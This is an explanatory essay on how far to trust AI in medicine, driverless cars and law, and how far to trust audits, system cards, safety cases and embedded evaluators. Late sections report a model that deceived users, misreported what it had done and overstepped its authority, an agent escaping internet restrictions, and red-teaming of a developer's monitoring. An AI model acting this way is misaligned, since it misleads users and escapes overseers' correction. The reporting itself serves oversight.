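Users like displays that show how likely an AI's answer is to be factual, which makes it harder to judge those displays by users' opinions. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 208 people who saw answers in several designs. Participants most preferred and trusted the version that coloured every phrase by how likely it was to be factual, and they said it made checking easier. That version deserves the extra trust only if the colours are accurate. A developer who tested it by asking people whether they trusted it would get the same encouraging result from colours assigned at random, at least until users found some of the errors.

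The case for AI systems admitting doubt is strongest when users can't see that anything is wrong. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) found that people who researched purchases with a language model decided faster than those who used ordinary search, but struggled to spot its mistakes because nothing in the text marked them. Hildebrandt (2026), in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, describes a more serious case in which a person with impaired sight holds two almost identical boxes of medicine and asks an AI system which is which. The system may guess without saying so. If it said it couldn't read the label, the person could turn the box, take another photograph or ask a neighbour.

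## Adoption in medicine, driverless cars and law

Hospitals, transport regulators and courts are better placed than an individual to judge an AI system, because they can demand test results, keep records and ban a product. Yet some systems have spread through these institutions with very little supporting evidence, while others remain rare despite a good record. Price, liability and convenience affect adoption as well as opacity, which people often blame when adoption is slow. Few researchers have measured these effects separately, and the reason someone gives in a survey may not be what decides whether a hospital buys a product.

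### What US authorisation of a medical device requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices may go on sale, including software that reads scans or predicts illness. Nearly all AI devices take a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,195 such clearances among 1,247 listed devices, or 96%. Manufacturers submit some performance tests but don't have to show that patients do better when doctors use the device. The older product may have entered the market the same way, so a whole line of devices can reach the market without a trial in patients.

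The FDA authorised about seven AI devices a year between 1995 and 2015, and 139 in 2022. By autumn 2026 its list had grown to 1,614 devices, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026).

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They could link 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial, and only 3 to results on outcomes such as death or serious illness. Most of the trials measured diagnostic accuracy instead. The counts may be too low, because the researchers found the trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, which may not mention every trial. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 39.4% of devices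 had published results, although the studies described in manufacturers' clearance documents mostly used existing records.

Konrad and colleagues cite a scoping review of 692 devices authorised up to 2023, which found a prospective post-market study in only 62 of the device documents (9.0%). Manufacturers may have run other studies later or described them only in confidential papers, so the 9.0% counts only studies that outsiders can see. The number of people in the tests was missing from 435 documents, and without it nobody can calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. Only 219 documents described the machine-learning technique, so much of the opacity of these devices is due to secrecy.

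Recall rates give a rough idea of whether medical devices with less evidence do worse. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported a recall rate of 7.8% for devices without a clinical study (17 of 218) and 2.6% for devices with one (13 of 505). Some of that difference may come from the type of device. Products that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers estimated that a typical radiology device had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and a 3.7% chance with one. The uncertainty around each estimate was much larger than the gap between them. Recalls can also miss serious faults, because a program that overlooks tumours without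 anyone noticing may never be recalled.

A cleared device may still be rarely used. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, found that products for assessing coronary artery disease (67,306 claims) and diabetic eye disease (15,097 claims) dominated billing between 2018 and mid-2023. Both kinds of product had payment codes and prospective studies behind them, so it is unclear from the claims whether the codes or the studies mattered more to their use. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, insurers cover cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that patients benefit, which gives manufacturers little reason to pay for a trial.

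### Generative AI and the FDA

By September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two products that draft reports on chest X-rays and have the agency's "breakthrough" status. That status can help a manufacturer through review but doesn't permit it to sell the product.

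In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might assess medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that nobody can test every question a user might ask, and that many manufacturers build on another company's model without knowing much about its training, so they may be unable to trace an error to its source. The agency is considering an assessment loosely based on how doctors qualify, with tests of knowledge and safe behaviour followed by evidence from real or realistic cases. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), it is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale if monitoring afterwards is closer. The discussion paper sets no requirements, and Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative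 AI in medtech?*, reports that the agency received hundreds of comments on it.

Opacity already affects which software the FDA regulates. Software that only advises a doctor can fall outside device regulation, depending partly on whether the doctor can evaluate the advice independently. A product that gives reasons a doctor can review may therefore reach the market with less regulation.

### The Epic sepsis model

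Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors try to treat it within hours. Epic, which makes the records software in many American hospitals, added a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis and alerted staff when the score was high. Hundreds of hospitals used it before outsiders had published a large evaluation. Epic had developed the model from about 405,000 patient visits at three health systems and gave hospitals its own accuracy figures. The model was a form of logistic regression, which statisticians can usually read easily, but outsiders couldn't inspect it, mainly because Epic kept the details private.

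*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported that the model would score a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. At Michigan it did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model produced alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%). Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis (7% of sepsis cases) who had not received antibiotics promptly and so might have benefited most from a warning.

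Epic disputed the findings, partly because hospitals could adjust the model to their own patients. In 2022 it released a revised version and advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then found another problem with how accuracy had been measured. When they counted scores from a patient's whole stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

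The FDA had not cleared the Epic model, so its failure is not evidence about the 510(k) route, although Abulibdeh and colleagues cite it in their criticism of cleared devices. It is better evidence that hospitals adopt models because they are convenient. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) found in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* that 65% of hospitals used predictive models in 2023, and that 79% of those hospitals had models from their records software supplier. Only 61% of the hospitals with models had checked accuracy on their own patients.

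The Epic model spread without much interpretability or validation, the two grounds for trust that Kelly distinguishes. Kelly proposes that a supplier should make three promises that a hospital can test:

- The system's stated probabilities match what happens to patients.
- It works for each group of patients it is meant for.
- It signals greater uncertainty when a patient is unlike those it learned from.

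The supplier would provide evidence for each promise, and the hospital would verify it. Checking the first promise on local patients at Michigan would have given the hospital a reason to adjust or reject the model.

### Trials with doctors and patients

Patients can ask a chatbot for advice without the FDA's permission, and OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom short descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home.

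Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. The models alone chose the right kind of care 56.3% of the time, and participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time. Participants often left out important facts, and some ignored a chatbot's correct suggestion. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may generate better questions. But testing these chatbots without users would still have greatly overstated how much they helped.

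Doctors can also trust AI too much. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate mistakes. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

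Good advice from AI can improve doctors' decisions. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, asked 92 doctors how they would manage difficult cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for those with ordinary resources, but took about two minutes longer per case. The scores came from written cases, so the trial doesn't show whether patients would do better.

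The largest of these studies, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), followed 39,849 visits to 15 clinics that the company Penda Health runs in Nairobi. A tool built on an OpenAI model read the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a red warning when it detected a serious problem. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. At first, clinicians left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits. After Penda coached its staff and followed up on ignored warnings, the share fell to about 20%.

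OpenAI helped run the study, and patients' reports of their recovery showed no significant difference. The result is still encouraging because the tool checked decisions that clinicians had already made. This reduces the risk that a clinician copies a wrong answer, although a false warning can still mislead them.

### Measured effects of opacity on patients' choices

Some experiments measure how opacity affects people's willingness to use medical AI. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found that people felt they understood a doctor's diagnosis better than an algorithm's. Much of that feeling was an illusion, because people became less sure they understood the doctor after trying to explain the doctor's reasoning. Brief explanations of how an algorithm worked made people more willing to use one. In a field test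 on Google, an ad for a skin-cancer app also attracted more clicks when it explained the algorithm.

This is evidence that opacity reduces adoption, though clicking on an advertisement involves little risk. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) found that people wanted AI systems to be understandable but generally chose accuracy when they could not have both. Neither paper measures the effect on hospitals, which usually decide what software their patients encounter. The survey of hospitals suggests that they have often adopted models despite limited testing, but it can't show how many more would have adopted a better-tested model.

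### The safety record of driverless cars

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of earlier driving in the Phoenix area with a trained person ready to take over, but only 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. These distances were too short to establish how often the cars would cause a serious injury. The cars use large neural networks to interpret their surroundings, and passengers cannot see why a car brakes or turns.

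The most independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. Its July 2026 study compared about 50 million driverless miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024 with human driving in the same places and years. Waymo's cars were in 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

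The IIHS had to decide which crashes to count, because driverless fleets must report contacts so minor that most drivers would never tell the police about them. The researchers judged that only 22% of 736 such reports described a crash that a reasonable person would have reported, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study is based on roughly 64 Waymo crashes, so even allowing only for chance, the true overall reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%.

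Waymo publishes larger and more recent figures of its own, which cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five urban areas up to the end of June 2026. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* gives the reductions and the number of crashes avoided, from which one can work out roughly how many crashes the cars were in:

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | Crashes avoided, by Waymo's estimate | Waymo crashes this implies |
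|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | about 185 |
| Injury at an intersection | 96% | 390 | about 16 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 86 | about 6 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | about 3 |

The figures in the last row depend on very few events. If the human benchmark is right, three crashes are compatible with a true reduction of about 85% to 99%, which would still be very large. The benchmark is harder to check. Human drivers don't report every minor injury to the police, so Waymo applies a 32% correction to the human figures. Without the correction, its cars would still have been in about three-quarters fewer injury crashes, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on it.

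Deaths are too rare to show on their own whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. At the American average that Kalra and Paddock used in their calculation for driverless cars, people driving the same distance as Waymo's cars would have caused about three deaths. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the same as that average. The average also includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's figures cover city streets.

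Critics raise other problems, several of which appear in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Some human drivers are in old cars, so the comparison may partly show the value of modern automatic braking. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues such totals can work as publicity and draw attention away from traffic jams and unusual failures. David Harkey, president of the IIHS, thinks current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. The IIHS could calculate a rate for Waymo only because the company volunteers its mileage. Other operators don't have to publish theirs, and Waymo's record is little evidence of how safe their cars are.

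### Why regulators agreed while many people refuse to ride

Federal law doesn't require a carmaker to get approval before selling a new car, and states set their own rules for driverless ones. California grants permits in stages, first for testing with a driver, then without one, and finally for paid service. None of these stages requires a company to explain how its neural networks reach each decision. Regulators can start with a few cars, watch for crashes and stop the service, as California did in October 2023 after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. They can therefore reasonably allow a small fleet on evidence that would be too weak for a national one.

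In a 2025 survey by the American Automobile Association, 53% of American drivers said they would not choose to ride in a driverless taxi. A regulator can accept some crashes if the total falls, but a passenger is deciding whether to give up control of one particular journey and can easily take an ordinary taxi instead. Most people in a national survey have also never had a chance to see how the cars behave.

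Opacity doesn't explain this refusal very well, since passengers can't inspect a taxi driver's mind either. Opacity may matter more when something goes wrong, because a human driver can say what happened. To measure its effect, researchers would have to offer similar people rides in driverless cars with and without explanations and count how many accept. An opinion survey can't separate the effect of opacity from the effects of unfamiliarity or fear of losing control.

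Waymo still drives only about one mile for every 15,000 that Americans drive. It added about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, while Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year. The cars carry expensive sensors, and the company must prepare for each new city and get permission where the law requires it. According to Infobae, officials in some large cities that have held back cite traffic disruption and lost driving jobs. Neither reason concerns opacity, and a better safety record might not change these officials' minds.

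### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers could use ChatGPT as soon as OpenAI released it, without any test of whether it could find real cases. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, but that exam doesn't require searching a legal database. In the American Bar Association's surveys, the share of lawyers using AI rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, even though about three-quarters of the lawyers in the later survey were worried about accuracy.

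The best-known early failure was *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in New York in which two lawyers filed a brief that cited six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of them told the judge he had not realised ChatGPT could make up cases. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or strongly implied that someone had relied on invented material. By late 2025 it contained more than 500 decisions, most of them from that year.

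Those cases can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. The database also misses fabrications that no one noticed. A rising count could mean that more people use the tools, that courts check more carefully, or both.

Courts have mostly responded by insisting on the existing rule that whoever signs a filing must verify it. Some judges require lawyers to disclose their use of AI or to certify that they have checked its output. Penalties have also grown. In 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, and a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 case quotations were invented. The High Court in London warned that lawyers could face contempt proceedings. Some judges have also failed to check AI-drafted text. Two American federal judges withdrew orders in 2025 and later said their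 staff had used AI to draft them.

### How often legal research tools are wrong

Companies that sell legal databases offer AI tools that search for real documents before answering, and some of these companies advertised their tools as free of invented citations. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put about 200 legal questions to several tools. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI research tool on 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database.

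The specialised tools were therefore better, but a lawyer still had to check their answers. Citing a real case for something the court never decided may be a harder error to catch than inventing a case, because the real case appears in a search. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, initially refused the researchers access to its tool, so buyers had to wait longer for an outside test.

Newer tools appear to be more accurate. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI reported that three legal research tools and ChatGPT each accurately answered about 80% of a set of American legal questions, compared with 71% for lawyers working without AI. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, so these results can't show whether their tools have improved.

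In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) asked 127 law students to complete realistic legal tasks with Vincent AI, which searches legal sources, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or without AI. Both tools made the students considerably more productive. Students using o1-preview produced some invented material, while those using Vincent produced about as much as students without AI. A tool that retrieves real sources can therefore save time without adding errors, at least for students who know that researchers will mark their work.

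### What the public thinks of legal AI

In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) asked 488 people in Germany about two uses of AI in a dispute between a tenant and a landlord. In one, each side asks a chatbot for legal advice. In the other, an AI system proposes a settlement without a human judge. Participants described the risks and benefits in their own words, then rated from 1 to 5 whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

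Respondents mentioned errors more than any other risk for both legal advice and settlement by AI. For legal advice, their next most common worries were that the system might lack information about the applicable law and that it lacked human judgement. The main benefits they mentioned were help with documents and procedures, and savings in time and money. The average rating was almost the same for advice (3.29) as for settlement (3.28). However, the European Union's AI Act classes settlement by AI as a high-risk use, which requires testing and risk assessment before sale, but doesn't class a chatbot that advises a tenant as high-risk.

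People who saw AI recommendations as fair were more likely to think the benefits outweighed the risks. This result is partly circular, since one of the three questions in the fairness score asked whether AI recommendations are trustworthy. Knowing more about AI or using it more often made no reliable difference, and neither did thinking that German courts are fair. All the factors together explained about 11% of the variation in people's ratings. The survey measured views of an imagined dispute, so it can't show who would act on a chatbot's advice.

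### Cheap checks and quick feedback

Users face considerable opacity in all three fields, so opacity can't easily explain why adoption went so differently. The cost of checking an output and the time before someone notices an error vary much more:

| System | Cost of checking one output | When an error comes to light | Adoption compared with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that finds legal cases | A few minutes in a database | Often within weeks, when an opponent or judge looks for the case | Ahead |
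| Sepsis alert | A clinician's examination, and often a blood test | Often never, because staff rarely learn what an earlier alert would have changed | Ahead |
| Driverless taxi | The passenger can't check | At once, if there is a crash | Behind for injuries, though too early to judge for deaths |

Checking AI output is cheaper in law than in medicine or driverless cars, but a cheap check prevents errors only when people know they need it. Suppose that looking up a citation costs $25 of a lawyer's time and filing an invented one costs $10,000 in fines and lost business. By the expected-cost rule, she should check if she thinks that more than 1 in 400 citations are false. The lawyer in *Mata* skipped the check because he thought the chance was zero. Cheap checks also help opponents and judges find the errors that lawyers miss, which may be why the legal profession learned about invented cases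 so soon.

Quick feedback explains how the evidence caught up with adoption better than it explains how fast adoption began. A crash is visible, and somebody usually has to report it, so regulators could learn from a small fleet before allowing a larger one. When the sepsis model missed a patient, a doctor might have noticed the illness anyway, or the patient might have died without anyone blaming the software, so it took a large study to reveal the pattern. Cost and convenience seem to better explain the initial speed of adoption, since the sepsis model was already in the hospitals' software and ChatGPT was free, while a driverless taxi service needs new cars. Three fields are too few to prove any of this, and they differ in other ways, including who can sue whom.

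Hospitals can get faster feedback by running a model silently, with its alerts hidden from staff, and comparing the alerts with later diagnoses. The Michigan data contained about 240 cases of sepsis a month. One month of silent running would have been enough to estimate the share of cases the model caught to within about 6 percentage points, which would have shown that it was missing more than half.

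## Outside checks before release

A hospital can run a model silently for a month before relying on its alerts, but members of the public can do nothing similar with a new language model. They depend on other people's checks, such as a developer's published test results, an auditor's report or a certificate. A good result should raise their trust only if a bad system would probably have done worse.

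### How much a passed audit should raise trust

Call a system sound if it is safe enough for its stated use, and unsound if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a passed audit:

odds of soundness after a pass = odds before × P(pass | sound) / P(pass | unsound)

If 100 AI systems are sound and 100 are unsound, a system picked at random has a 50% chance of being sound. A lenient auditor passes 95% of the sound systems and 80% of the unsound ones. Of those 175 passes, 95 go to sound systems, so a pass raises confidence that a system is sound from 50% to only 54%. A strict auditor also passes 95% of the sound systems but only 10% of the unsound ones. Of those 105 passes, 95 go to sound systems, so a pass raises confidence to 90%.

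The two auditors treat sound systems identically. The whole difference comes from what they do with unsound ones, which the public rarely gets to see. Small changes in the arrangements can also use up most of a strict auditor's advantage:

| Who passed the system | Confidence after a pass, from even odds |
|---|---|
| A lenient auditor | 54% |
| A strict auditor | 90% |
| An auditor who is equally likely to be strict or lenient | 68% |
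| A strict auditor who examines only the area where 30% of unsound systems have their fault | 58% |
| One of three strict auditors, when the developer publishes only a pass | 79% |

The last row assumes that the three auditors reach their verdicts independently.

A failed audit should lower confidence in the system from 50% to about 5% if the auditor is strict, and to 20% if the auditor is lenient. About 13 independent passes from lenient auditors would raise confidence as much as one pass from a strict auditor, but auditors who all work from material the developer selected aren't independent.

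The direct way to measure how often an auditor passes unsound systems is to submit some that are known to be unsound. Evaluators already do something similar with the automated monitors that developers use to catch misbehaviour. METR (2026) reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. Nobody has published comparable trials of outside evaluators that are large enough to determine the 10% or the 80%, so readers have to estimate those figures from the terms on which evaluators work.

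### System cards and published forecasts

A developer writes its own system card and chooses most of the tests in it. The developer of an unsound system can publish a card as easily as any other, so the existence of a card is almost no evidence that a system is sound. Some cards leave out safety altogether. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that the card for DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, mentions no pre-release safety tests. DeepSeek may have run some and not published the results, but outsiders can't tell.

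Even a longer system card can leave out part of its reasoning. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that system cards put observed behaviour next to conclusions about safety but rarely explain how the first supports the second. Readers are left to assume that the model behaves the same way outside the tests.

Developers also can't report faults they haven't noticed. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter against misuse (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The disclosure appeared in the section on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had previously missed the gap, and it revised its earlier assessment. The disclosure is a reason to take the company's later reports more seriously, but it came too late for people who had relied on the earlier ones.

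Something similar happened at OpenAI, this time before the public had access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that the company had trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access.

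David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in an essay on 3 October that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough, according to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He blamed the culture of moving from launch to launch more than a lack of rules. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. This is one former employee's judgement, but few people know better how such reports are written.

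The most useful parts of a card are those that a company wanting only to reassure readers would have left out, such as OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

Developers could also publish forecasts of misbehaviour before release and let someone check them afterwards. A correct forecast should raise trust in the developer's methods only if poor methods would probably have got it wrong. In 11 of 20 categories of misbehaviour, OpenAI's simulations of real use gave better forecasts than assuming no change. If the categories were independent, a method with no advantage over that assumption would do better in exactly 11 of them about 16% of the time. A method with a 70% chance of doing better in each category would get exactly 11 about 6.5% of the time. Someone who started out thinking these two possibilities equally likely should now put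 the chance that OpenAI's method is the better one at 29%.

A forecast would be more useful to the public if the developer could not revise it after release and if outsiders counted the failures. OpenAI's study met neither condition.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives this definition and traces the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes the method for the most capable AI models, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

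The safety case for the drug chatbot might begin with the claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its answers are dangerous. The developer would then have to defend four supporting claims: that the test questions resemble what patients ask, that the graders notice dangerous answers, that the chatbot answered enough questions safely to support the figure, and that the released version is the one tested. A critic can challenge any of these. If each has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 66%, which a list of test scores would not show.

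On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the procedure:

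1. The training team writes a case that covers how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
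4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
5. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to verify it.

OpenAI would also publish its findings after a serious incident. The company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

The dissent report is the most promising part because it gives someone the job of finding the fault. But the person who writes it and everyone with a veto work for OpenAI. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review when a model moves from research to internal use and another when it moves from internal use to release.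 A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decisions.

Older industries have learned that a safety case can mislead. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case had missed the danger. It also found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had looked for documentation to support that assumption.

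Outside reviewers can push a developer to revise its safety arguments. METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that argued that the risk from models automating research was low. For its updated review, METR had five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) then said it expected Anthropic to change the public report in the ways the updated review anticipated. A review that makes a developer rewrite its argument is better evidence that the reviewer was strict than a review that ends in praise.

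### The withheld release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra had begun to reach customers. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. She said it was also worse at staying within its authority, continuing tasks without asking permission and sometimes trying to use outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

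OpenAI said it hoped to reuse the same base model, the version that exists before later training, for future members of the GPT-6 family. The decision was separate from its pause in training its most capable models, which came after an agent escaped internet restrictions.

OpenAI gave up a launch after its internal tests found a fault, which gives outsiders reason to think the tests don't pass everything. This should somewhat raise trust in the models OpenAI does release, since it lowers the estimated rate at which unsound models get through. But a single refusal can't establish that rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many unsound models passed.

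The faults were also ones that customers would have noticed and disliked. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. The decision is weaker evidence of how the company would handle a model that its customers loved but that endangered someone else. OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 is a reason for concern, because many users had liked its answers in trials.

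### Evaluators inside the companies

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR researchers received company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four things that Anthropic thinks an evaluator needs: expertise, including the ability to notice when a test has failed because a model is pretending; financial and operational independence; access to information about how the company trained the model; and freedom to publish.

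Only METR has this level of access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of the August Risk Report on those terms. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

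OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) and *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) report the terms. The table compares these terms with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

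| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits on access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, without a veto; Anthropic can redact narrow categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether anyone would notice | Must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff it has not approved in advance | Two reports, with redactions; remarks by staff only if OpenAI confirms them or Apollo can prove them separately |
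| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | That run only, in the first phase | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models and documents | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The insides of models during training | "Deep access", which the announcement doesn't define | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

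These are useful investigations, but OpenAI's terms give evaluators far less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She added that conversations with staff help outsiders find their blind spots. According to thezvi, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

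OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who worked with outside evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" and said the company wanted to drop it quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

These narrow checks provide the same kind of evidence as the auditor in the first table who looks only where 30% of unsound systems have their fault. If METR found nothing alarming in the one training run it examines, that would be reassuring about that run, but much less so about the next model.

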